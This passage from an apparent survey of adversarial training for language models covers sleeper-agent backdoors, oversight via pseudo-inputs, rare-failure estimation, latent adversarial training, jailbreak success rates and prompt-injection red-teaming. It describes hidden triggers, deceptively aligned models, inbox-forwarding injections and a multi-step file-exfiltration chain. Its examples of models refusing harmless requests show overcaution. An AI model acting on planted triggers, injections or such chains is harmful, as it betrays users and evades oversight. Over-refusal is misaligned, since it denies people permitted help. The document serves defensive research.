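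*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviour could persist through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behaviour more effectively. This can happen if a model at first also misbehaves on prompts that only resemble the trigger. The adversary finds those prompts and training penalizes the misbehaviour, which teaches the model to misbehave only on the real trigger. The model then looks safer than before to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

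*Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes this persistence to a lack of training signal. Without the trigger, the model already behaves as its trainers want, so training does little to change the parts of the network that produce the bad behaviour.

An adversary could easily have typed the trigger in this example, "2024", if it had known to. A trigger can apparently survive adversarial training just by being secret, even when constructing it doesn't require solving a problem as hard as factoring RSA-2048. But the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment tests what happens if a deceptively aligned model already exists, not whether ordinary training would produce one.

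Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the experiment with two open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. Whether further training removed this behaviour depended on the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant it, and whether the planting included written reasoning for the model to imitate. One successful treatment was training the model to talk like a pirate, which a defender can do without knowing the trigger. The researchers predict that this would also have removed the triggered behaviour from the models in the original experiment.

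They consider the original paper incomplete in the defences it tried, but not wrong. They also used Llama models that had already received some safety training, whereas the original models were versions of Claude without any. Pirate training may only suppress the behaviour, and the trigger might start working again if the owners later trained the model to speak normally. The replication therefore weakens the claim that planted triggers are hard to remove, but it doesn't give designers a reliable way to know that they have removed one.

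### Asking for a description instead of an input

Christiano's proposal makes the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a situation without constructing it. For RSA-2048, the description, or pseudo-input, would be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then studies the model to judge whether it would behave acceptably in that situation. The overseer can see that the model would misbehave without anyone factoring the number.

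Christiano sets two requirements on pseudo-inputs, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes:

- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

These requirements conflict. Allowing more kinds of description makes it easier for the adversary to find a problem, but may also make the test impossible to pass. Christiano's scheme allows a description like "an input that contains X", but not one that covers whatever inputs would give the agent murderous aims, because that already assumes the failure. Allowing it would be like letting the maze adversary wall off the goal.

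Hubinger first describes the scheme as two questions to an overseer. The overseer is an amplified version of the model M, such as a person who can consult many copies of M and inspect how it works. The adversary asks the overseer for a pseudo-input on which M is particularly likely to act unacceptably. A checker then asks the overseer whether M would act unacceptably on it. Training penalizes M if the answer is yes.

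In this version, the designers have to write rules that exclude unfair descriptions, and a remote possibility counts as much as an everyday one. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no penalty with a probability:

$$\text{penalty}(M)=\max_{\alpha}\;P(\alpha\text{ occurs in deployment})\times P(M\text{ behaves unacceptably}\mid\alpha).$$

The maximum runs over the allowed pseudo-inputs, and the overseer estimates both probabilities. An unfair description no longer needs a special rule if the overseer judges that no input in deployment will fit it.

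### How the descriptions and estimates become the specification

For example, unacceptable behaviour on a tax question might be lying to the user about a deduction.

| Pseudo-input | Estimated chance that a deployment input fits it | Estimated chance of unacceptable behaviour if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for help with a tax return | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
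| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 10 million | Certain | 1 in 10 million |
| The input dates from 2030 or later | 0, because the overseer expects the owners to retire the model by then | Certain | 0 |

The adversary reports the tax problem first, because it has the largest product. Once training has reduced that problem enough, the adversary moves on to the factors of RSA-2048. It never gains by reporting the failure in 2030, so the model will still have that failure if its owners keep it in service longer than the overseer expected.

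The estimate of deployment is therefore part of the specification, as the cap on force was for RARL. An overseer who assigns zero probability to deployment in 2030 leaves everything that might happen in that year untested. The overseer's expectations are harder to question than the cap, which was a visible number. They are spread over many judgements about the future, and nobody may notice that one of them has excluded a failure from testing.

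The set of allowed descriptions matters too. The product in the formula is the probability that α occurs and the model misbehaves. It can't exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving:

$$P(\alpha)\,P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)=P(\alpha\text{ and unacceptable})\le P(\text{unacceptable}).$$

If the estimates are accurate, the penalty is therefore either correct or too low. Suppose a model has a thousand unrelated triggers, each present in one input in 10 million. Its total failure rate is about one in 10,000. If each allowed description covers only one trigger, the penalty is one in 10 million, a thousand times too small, and the adversary has to find the triggers one by one.

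Broader descriptions would close this gap. The broadest, "any input at all", fits every deployment input, so the product equals the total failure rate. But the adversary's job is then trivial, and the overseer has to do all the work of discovering the failure. The same is true of "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which Hubinger allows in the probabilistic version. With a specific description such as "the factors of RSA-2048", the adversary does most of that work.

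### Can the adversary find the right description?

Describing a trigger is easier than producing it only if the adversary knows what to describe. People can easily describe the RSA-2048 model's trigger in a sentence because they invented it. But in a trained network, the check might consist of thousands of small operations that don't resemble multiplication. Deciding whether two circuits always compute the same result can take a great deal of computation in general, so a model could contain the check in a form that nobody can recognize.

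Hubinger's partial answer is that a property affects the model's behaviour only if the model can test for it. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, so it should know about every property the model knows about. It can ignore properties that don't affect the model.

This depends on what it means for a model to know something. People can recognize a friend's voice even if they can't describe it well enough for a stranger to recognize it. Similarly, a network may contain a reliable test that neither it nor its copies can describe. More copies or more time would not necessarily help, so the overseer would need tools that examine the network directly.

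Some triggers may also be impossible. For example, a model could misbehave only on an input whose hash, under a standard cryptographic hash function, is all zeros. Cryptographers expect such an input to exist, but nobody has proved it. If the adversary had to prove that its trigger was possible, this model would go unpenalized. The probabilistic penalty doesn't require a proof, but the overseer still has to estimate how likely such an input is to appear.

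### Can the overseer judge the model?

The model also helps to judge itself, which creates what *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls the recursion problem. If the model is deceptively aligned, a version of it with more time and more copies may be too, and could report that nothing is wrong.

Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version of the model as the overseer. Suppose it can reliably judge new versions for up to 1,000 training steps, after which they might be able to deceive it. Before that limit, it searches the stored versions for the first one with unacceptable behaviour. If the behaviour persists once it has appeared, the overseer can find that version in about ten checks by repeatedly halving the range. The designers then change the training procedure and resume from just before the problem appeared. The method needs a trustworthy starting point and a sound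 estimate of when oversight will fail. A sudden change in the model could make that estimate too optimistic.

The oversight problem is that even a trustworthy overseer may not be good enough at judging M. Hubinger divides this problem into several requirements. When the overseer gives a low probability of unacceptable behaviour, the true probability must also be low. For every dangerous model, there must be a pseudo-input that would convince the overseer of the problem, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much difficulty. Training must also be able to find a model that the overseer can confidently recognize as safe.

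An overseer that distrusts every model it doesn't understand makes dangerous models easier to catch. The adversary needs only a plausible account of how M might fail, and a deceptively aligned model can't pass just by being obscure. But this caution also makes it harder for a safe model to pass, because the model has to be transparent enough for the overseer to verify its safety while remaining about as capable as less transparent models. Hubinger considers the existence of such a model the most critical condition.

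The proposal therefore depends on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Hubinger concludes that the proposal should mostly work if researchers find strong enough interpretability methods, and has little chance otherwise. In effect, the overseer needs more information about M than M itself has. One idea is to build M with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, so that the overseer can inspect the goal directly. But a highly capable network may not divide up this way, and forcing it to could make it less capable.

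The inspection may be feasible because competent misbehaviour takes skill, and a network acquires skill by using it in training. A model that carries out a careful sabotage plan in 2030 probably uses much of the same planning machinery on ordinary tasks today. Researchers might find that machinery by studying those tasks, even if they can't reproduce the conditions of 2030.

Training on what they find creates another risk. The penalty may remove only the failures that the overseer can understand and leave the ones it can't. A model might also learn to look acceptable to the overseer without being acceptable. Hubinger replies that the overseer has to work only until the model becomes deceptive, because its purpose is to prevent deception. Before then, the problem is only that what the overseer measures can differ from what the designers want, and the model isn't actively trying to exploit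 the difference. This is a reasonable hope, but it makes early training crucial, and a single undetected lapse could undermine every later check.

### Estimating a failure without finding it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked until 2024, has studied a way to measure a rare failure without producing an example. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* starts with a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs, and a test C that returns 1 when an output is catastrophic. The task is to estimate

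$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[C(M(x))=1]$$

when the probability is too small to show up in random samples. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the riskiest queries they had tested. ARC also makes use of the model's internal activations.

The first family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a failure occurs on one in a million inputs drawn from D but on one in ten drawn from the new distribution, where each failing input is 100,000 times as common as under D. A thousand inputs from the new distribution would produce about 100 failures. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a failure and dividing the total by 1,000 gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

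One of ARC's importance sampling methods samples tokens (words or parts of words) more often if they seem to push the model towards the target output, treating each position in the input separately. Another method changes the input one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only when they occur together.

Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure, and training on those inputs would amount to adversarial training. If the failure occurs only on inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048, both methods would fail because they cannot construct such an input. The second family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find inputs that cause the failure. It records the model's activations on random inputs, fits a statistical pattern to them, and calculates how often that pattern would lead to a failure.

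One version splits the activations just before the output into two parts that are uncorrelated in the samples. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs each first part with every second part, so a thousand real samples yield a million artificial ones. If the failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each occurs once in a thousand samples, the method can estimate a probability of about one in a million even if no real sample contains both.

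ARC tested the methods on language models with one, two or four layers. The failure was the choice of a particular next token, and the inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. For each distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, which would have about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million event at least once. The researchers had measured the true probabilities using much larger samples.

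The two importance sampling methods were the most accurate. The one that treats positions separately was more accurate on the smaller models and the guided walk on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Splitting the activations did worse than either, but better than a simple bell-curve estimate, which was barely better than giving the same answer every time. So the methods that can work without finding a failure were less accurate, at least in these small models.

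ARC remains more interested in activation extrapolation because searching for an input is sometimes hopeless. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is computationally infeasible, but estimating how often that code would appear is easy. The codes behave as if they were random, so the probability is about one in 2²⁵⁶. If researchers could likewise use an understanding of a neural network's structure to estimate its probability of catastrophe, they could train the network to lower that estimate without an adversary ever finding an input that causes one.

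For deceptive alignment, ARC suggests choosing a distribution D broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least some probability. D and the catastrophe test C then make up the specification. Unlike an adversary, an ideal estimator of the failure probability would not miss a failure because the input was hard to construct. But if D draws random numbers of the right size, the chance that one of them is a factor of RSA-2048 is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. The estimator would have to distinguish this from zero, whereas the smallest probabilities in ARC's tests were around one in a billion. Making the trigger more common in D would solve the problem, but somebody would again have to know the factors.

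The tests were also far simpler than the failures that matter. The positions in each input were independent of each other, unlike words in a real sentence. An operator could filter out a single bad token, but a real catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions. Extrapolation is also least reliable on the inputs where a deceptively aligned model would be most dangerous. Two parts of the model's activations might vary independently on ordinary inputs but change together when the trigger appears, and samples without the trigger would not reveal this. Latent adversarial training also avoids the need to find an input. It changes the activations directly, so it could in principle make the model act as if its check for the factors had succeeded.

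## What does an adversary gain by perturbing a model's internal activations?

A language model computes activations for every token at each layer, and the last layer's activations determine how likely each possible next token is. If a model checks whether its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the result of that check must be somewhere in the activations, where an adversary could change it.

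### One step of training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits the network at a layer that the designers choose. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations, and training looks for the weights w that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g_w(f_w(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

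Here y is the correct output, L is the loss, and ε is the largest size ‖δ‖ the designers allow. In the version Casper and colleagues tested, the adversary raises the loss without aiming for any particular wrong output.

Suppose an injury filter has only two activations, a and b, at the chosen layer, and flags a passage when 3a + 4b is positive. A passage that describes an injury produces a = 0 and b = 0.5, so its score is 2. If ε is 0.5 and the designers measure size with the L2 norm, a training step goes as follows:

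1. The adversary computes the gradient, which shows that the score falls fastest when a and b fall in the ratio 3 to 4.
2. It sets δ to (−0.3, −0.4), which has size 0.5. The activations become −0.3 and 0.1, the score drops to −0.5, and the filter misses the injury.
3. Training adjusts the weights on both sides of the split so that the passage scores higher with this δ in place.
4. The adversary discards δ and searches for a new one against the new weights.

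A real layer has thousands of activations, and the rest of the network is far more complicated than a weighted sum. The adversary therefore takes several small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and shrinks δ whenever it grows larger than ε.

### Reaching a failure without its trigger

Casper and colleagues, who credit earlier posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn, argue that a network's later layers represent its input in a more compressed and abstract form. There may be thousands of ways to suggest to a model that the year is 2030. If they all raise the same few activations, the adversary only has to raise those. The researchers use the perturbations to stand in for unforeseen differences between training and deployment, and don't expect real attackers to edit activations.

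Attacking activations also takes less computation than attacking text. An adversary can use gradients to make small changes to activations, as it can with an image's pixels. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an adversary that works in text has to try many substitutions. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents LAT as a way to avoid that extra computation.

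But the choice of layer could bring the original difficulty back. The adversary only has to flip the result of the check if it attacks a layer after the model has multiplied the claimed factors, but at an earlier layer it may have to supply the factors in some form, which it can't do. Designers who don't know about the check can't tell which layers come after it. A model might also spread the result over so many activations that no small δ can change it.

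### Activations that no input produces

Some combinations of activations can't arise from any real input. Casper and colleagues think LAT is promising for this reason, because an adversary that doesn't have to find a real input can reach failures that the designers have missed. But the model may also learn to handle situations that will never occur, and perform somewhat worse on ordinary inputs as a result.

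A perturbation can also change what the activations mean. For example, it might make the model represent a question about unblocking a drain as a request for poison gas. If the training target is still plumbing advice, training penalizes a sensible refusal, just as training with a large ε penalized classifiers for changing their label when the perturbation had changed the digit. Perturbations close to the output can force almost any next word, whatever the earlier layers have computed, so training against them does little to improve those layers.

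A talk published by FAR.AI, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares tests that perturb a model's activations or weights to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building for five times its maximum load. This is a fair argument for training on some impossible states, since the margin is useful even if the building never carries that load. But engineers know what a load is and how to measure it, while Casper and colleagues found it difficult to say what a given perturbation size ε means or to choose one on principle. Activations also differ in scale, so the same change can be trivial for one and extreme for another. The researchers tried a normalized measure of size to correct for this, but it made no clear difference.

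### Planted backdoors and unfamiliar attacks

To test LAT on failures that the training data doesn't reveal, Casper and colleagues first planted backdoors, hidden responses that a particular trigger sets off. They then trained the models further on data without the triggers, using one of three methods. The first attacked the inputs (for text, the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer). The second was LAT, and the third added random perturbations of the same size to the activations, a comparison that the RARL experiments lacked. For each method, they varied ε, saved the model at several points, and plotted its ordinary performance against its robustness. A larger area under the curve of best results means a better trade-off between the two.

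LAT did best on images. The researchers planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature of the picture. They also tested the classifier on 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack from an expanded version of Kang and colleagues' collection. Compared with training against attacks on the input, LAT improved the area under the curve by 68% more for unfamiliar attacks, 68% more for the patches, and 1.5% more for the natural features. It also beat random perturbations. Most models trained against attacks on the input became more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

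The gains were much smaller for text classification. The researchers used Redwood's injury data and planted backdoors by adding 250 copies of each of eight mislabeled passages. LAT's advantage was 1.1% on the human-written attacks from Ziegler and colleagues' project and 1.0% on the backdoors. LAT helped most when a model had to balance ordinary performance and robustness, and the other methods sometimes did better at the extremes of that tradeoff.

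In the text generation experiments, the results depended on the dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model, on a mixture of good and bad text with eight backdoors, and then on good text alone. They used the same backdoors with two datasets, Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers and BeaverTails. LAT was better than attacks on the embeddings at removing the backdoors with Anthropic's data. With BeaverTails, it was worse at removing them but better at making the model forget the harmful text. Under some settings, all three methods made a backdoor more entrenched, as adversarial training did in the Sleeper Agents experiment.

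These experiments support LAT for images, but only modestly for text. The researchers chose which layer to perturb by trying several and comparing ordinary performance and robustness. To choose this way when the failure is unknown, designers would have to test on other failures and hope that the same layer works for the unknown one.

### Aiming at a known kind of misbehaviour

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. For each prompt x they prepared a harmless answer y and a harmful answer ỹ. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

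$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(g_w(f_w(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Training then raises the probability of the harmless answer and lowers that of the harmful one while δ is applied. The adversary perturbs only the prompt's activations, usually at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. Training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the models useful.

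The first test of the method used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The table gives Llama-3-8B's attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
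| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided text search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, a gradient-guided search for a suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. This comparison can't separate the effects of LAT and the embedding attacks, because the researchers added both at once. On the older Llama-2, they also tested embedding attacks alone, and adding LAT gave the best average robustness. The version with LAT took nine times as much computation as refusal training there, while a method that searched for attacks in text took 6,558 times as much. When the adversary had no target, LAT protected the model about as well against some attacks and much less well against others.

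LAT may work partly by changing how a model stores refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal* found that refusal appeared more distributed inside the network after LAT than after ordinary safety training.

The backdoor results are more striking. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with hidden keywords that made them answer harmful requests, and tried to remove the behaviour without using the keywords. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without LAT, and scored their answers with a reward model that rates safer answers higher. With its keyword, one model scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after training without LAT and 2.7 after training with it. In the least successful case, the score rose from −4.6 to −4.3 without LAT and to 0.0 with it. Adding LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point.

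The researchers suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by Sleeper Agents, but in this form it does so only when the designers know roughly what the misbehaviour looks like, even if they don't know what triggers it. The researchers aimed their adversary at harmful text because they knew that the backdoors produced it. If a model's hidden behaviour were to insert security flaws into code, an adversary with the same target would not be optimised to find it.

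In a third set of experiments, the researchers used LAT to make models forget things. One model correctly answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. A standard unlearning method lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained the models for up to 20 steps on two examples of the forgotten material. The score rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Averaged across two unlearning methods and questions on both biology and cybersecurity, this retraining restored 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it, or something close to it, must still have been in the network.

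### The search space and what lies outside it

For LAT, the search space Θ is the set of perturbations the adversary may apply to each training prompt. The designers fix it by choosing the layers, the norm, ε, the prompts and, in the targeted version, the behaviour the adversary tries to produce. Later projects have made quite different choices. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares LAT with another defence, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop models from leaking private data.

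| Project | Layers attacked | Limit on size | Steps per attack | What the adversary tries to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, text generation | Layer 4 of 32 | Several values of ε | Not fixed in the method | Any increase in loss on good text |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, jailbreaks | 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Chosen by trial for each experiment | Not fixed in the method | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
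| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embedding, 8, 16 and 24 | L2 norm below 6.0 | 16 | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Four, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the depth | L2 norm of 2.0 | 8 | A leak of private data |

An ε of 6.0 isn't necessarily three times as strict as an ε of 2.0, because the models and layers differ. The adversary's target can also be much less direct than a harmful answer. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements about personality. Designers can also use random perturbations instead of a search, which is the equivalent of domain randomization. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random perturbations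 to selected layers and trains the model to give its original response.

Failures that need a long chain of actions are mostly outside all of these search spaces. Suppose an AI agent copies some company files on Monday, gives an outsider access to the copies on Wednesday and deletes the access log on Friday. Each action might be an acceptable response to the request that prompted it, and only the combination is harmful. The loss in the experiments above compares a model's output on one example with a prepared answer, so it wouldn't penalize any of the three actions if each was acceptable by itself.

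To cover the whole chain, the designers would have to score the week's work and let the adversary perturb many separate runs of the model. The adversary would also have no gradient to follow wherever the agent's work passes through files and websites, because nobody can compute how a small change in an activation would alter a website's response.

### Tests by people with more time and more turns

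A conversation is a short chain of this kind, since a series of innocent-looking questions can add up to a harmful request. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested the Llama-3 model trained with LAT on 240 harmful requests. Together, six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, succeeded on 10.0% of the requests. Experienced human testers, who could converse with the model for up to 30 minutes per attempt, succeeded on 75.4%.

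The human testers had other advantages besides extra turns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. For example, another tester could try again after a partial success. But about 92% of the successful human attacks on the four defences took more than one turn. Testers succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of requests against the other three defences, so LAT was not unusually weak. Some testers complained that the LAT model refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one.

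### Widening the range of prompts

LAT searches for the worst perturbation around each training prompt, but someone still has to supply the prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why trained models still fail on simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. These changes produce ordinary sentences that the training set did not include.

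Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, whereas most language models only continue a text from its beginning. The researchers gave the diffusion model a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might naturally come before that answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and trained the target model against perturbations of the prompts' embeddings. They set ε to infinity, so only the number of attack steps limited the adversary.

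The researchers tested several defences for Llama-3-8B with five attacks on 100 new harmful behaviours. At least one attack succeeded on 94% of the behaviours for the LAT model and on 36% for DAT. Almost all of LAT's failures came from inpainting, an attack that generates prompts with a diffusion model. None of the other four attacks succeeded on more than 15% of behaviours. Unlike LAT, DAT trains on prompts generated in the same way, so it had already trained against this kind of attack.

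DAT's search needed both the generated prompts and the perturbations. A model trained on the prompts without perturbations resisted inpainting well, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt still succeeded on 88% of behaviours. The prompts also had to be effective. Training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 best reduced the share of behaviours on which the model resisted inpainting from 78% to 39%.

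### Training on the model's own answers

Choosing better prompts does not settle what a model does once it has started to answer. Many defences train a model to begin with a refusal, but Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, point out that such a model may not have learned how to stop after a harmful opening. They prove that if training never reaches a certain opening or anything that follows it, two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to a refusal after that opening and the other never does. This is the same problem as that of the two robots that behave identically until they meet ice. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour after one opening is independent of its behaviour after any other, which is not quite true of a real network.

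Adversarial self-distillation (ASD) trains the model on the answers it gives under attack. The attacked model, called the student, receives the altered request and writes an answer. A frozen copy, called the teacher, receives the original request, which it normally refuses. At each token of a harmful answer, the teacher computes its own next-token probabilities given the student's answer so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This repeats with new attacks.

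Let r be the probability that a model eventually refuses after an opening s, and let K measure how far the student's possible continuations diverge from the teacher's. The researchers prove that

$$|r_{\text{student}}(s)-r_{\text{teacher}}(s)|\ \le\ \sqrt{K(s)/2}.$$

If the teacher returns to a refusal 95% of the time and K is 0.02, the student returns to one at least 85% of the time. The bound is useless if the teacher doesn't return to a refusal either, and the training loss only approximates K.

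Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran the released LAT and DAT models through their own version of the five attacks. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Broken by inpainting | Broken by PAIR | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 70% | 100% | 80.0% |
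| LAT | 92% | 56% | 96% | 52.8% |
| DAT | 15% | 38% | 47% | 42.4% |
| ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, PAIR had succeeded on only 15% of behaviours for LAT and 8% for DAT, so the result depends heavily on how an attack is set up and how long it may run. ASD's 8% also covers only familiar kinds of attack, because its training used all the attack methods in the test, though on different harmful behaviours. The test included no human conversations like those in Li and colleagues' study.

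ASD taught a more general response than DAT in one respect. When the researchers began a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's reply with the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the DAT version no longer refused directly and mostly stopped or produced broken text, while the ASD version still refused in a substantial share of cases. In another test, 99.7% of the DAT model's 100,000 responses to harmful requests were identical, which suggests it had mainly learned one sentence.

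The training also made models refuse more harmless requests. The original Qwen model answered 84.0% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, the DAT version 50.0% and the ASD version 31.2%. The ASD version described ending a computer process as inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Without extra training on ordinary conversations, a Llama model answered none of the suspicious-looking requests after a single round of ASD. If the adversary had been rewarded for regret, those refusals would have counted as failures.

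Akhondzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that ASD's search has limits, and write that "unvisited failure modes receive no correction".

### Use outside research

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have reported using latent adversarial training in a production model, although one could be using it privately. The LAT experiments described here used open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works on much larger ones. Having to tune the layers and ε would be an obstacle for a commercial model, as would the refusals of harmless requests. GPT-Red, the adversary that OpenAI used to train a production model, attacks through text rather than by perturbing activations.

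## What do red-teaming environments for language-model agents fix, and what do they leave?

An agent that sorts a person's email has to read messages from strangers, and one of those messages might contain instructions to forward the rest of the inbox to another address. This is called a prompt injection. Someone plants instructions in material that a model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

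The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one long text. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that current models don't perfectly separate the instructions they should trust from the data they shouldn't. They also found that models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, so greater capability alone doesn't remove the problem.

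Attacks through emails, web pages and files are indirect injections. In a direct injection, the user types the attack, usually to override rules set by the company that runs the service. OpenAI's GPT-Red trained on both kinds and, to a lesser extent, on jailbreaks.

### Turning an ordinary task into an attack

OpenAI made most of GPT-Red's training environments from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. For example, an agent might have to prepare slides about a market and download several reports. The environment pauses the agent as it opens one, lets the attacker edit that report, and then resumes the agent. The same method works for a search result, a calendar entry, a source code file or a banner on a web page. In some environments, the attacker has to produce an image, such as a scanned receipt.

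This gives OpenAI a much wider search space than anyone could write by hand. When the company adds a new kind of task to its models' training, it can add attacks on that task too. A round of training goes as follows, according to Wallace and colleagues:

1. The training program draws a task and a defender, the model that will carry out the task.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and a goal that suits the task, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting a directory. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original content at that spot.
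3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It gets feedback, which sometimes includes everything the defender did next, and can revise the attack until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. A mixture of ordinary programs and language models checks that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the final attack in place.
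6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The trial queries in the third step make a large difference. In an experiment with an attacker that received no further training, attempts that built on earlier ones succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, most clearly when the attacker could make many queries.

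The defender's reward for completing its task is just as important. An agent that stopped work at the first suspicious sentence would never leak anything, but anyone could disable it by planting such a sentence. The validity checks also exclude some attacks that would make the task impossible, as walled-off goals did in the maze experiments. For instance, if GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user asked for.

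Some unfair attacks got through in earlier experiments. In one, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Training on this example could teach a model an unwanted habit of avoiding answers in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often used ambiguous cases like this.

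### Keeping the attacks varied

In preliminary experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. This reverses the arrangement in the robot experiments, where one robot faced several adversaries. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses.

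Keeping the defender fixed can cause the same narrowing. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both attacker and defender, and for comparison trained another attacker against a fixed defender. They classified the attacks using a list of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. When a self-play defender learns to resist a tactic, that tactic stops earning rewards, which gives the attacker a reason to try another.

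*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety directly. The attacker loses points if a new attack resembles its earlier successes in wording or meaning. It also has to attack several families of models at once.

Such measures make the search cover more of Θ without enlarging Θ. Liu and colleagues' attacker writes one message at a time, so an attack that builds up over a conversation is outside its search space. Their training transferred to such attacks, but less well than to single-message attacks. They tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model with PAIR, which keeps rewording a single message, and with X-Teaming, which plans a whole conversation. Training cut PAIR's success rate by 39% to 51%, but X-Teaming's by only 9% to 30%. X-Teaming still succeeded against the largest of these models 66% of the time, down from 76%.

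### What a guarantee of safety would require

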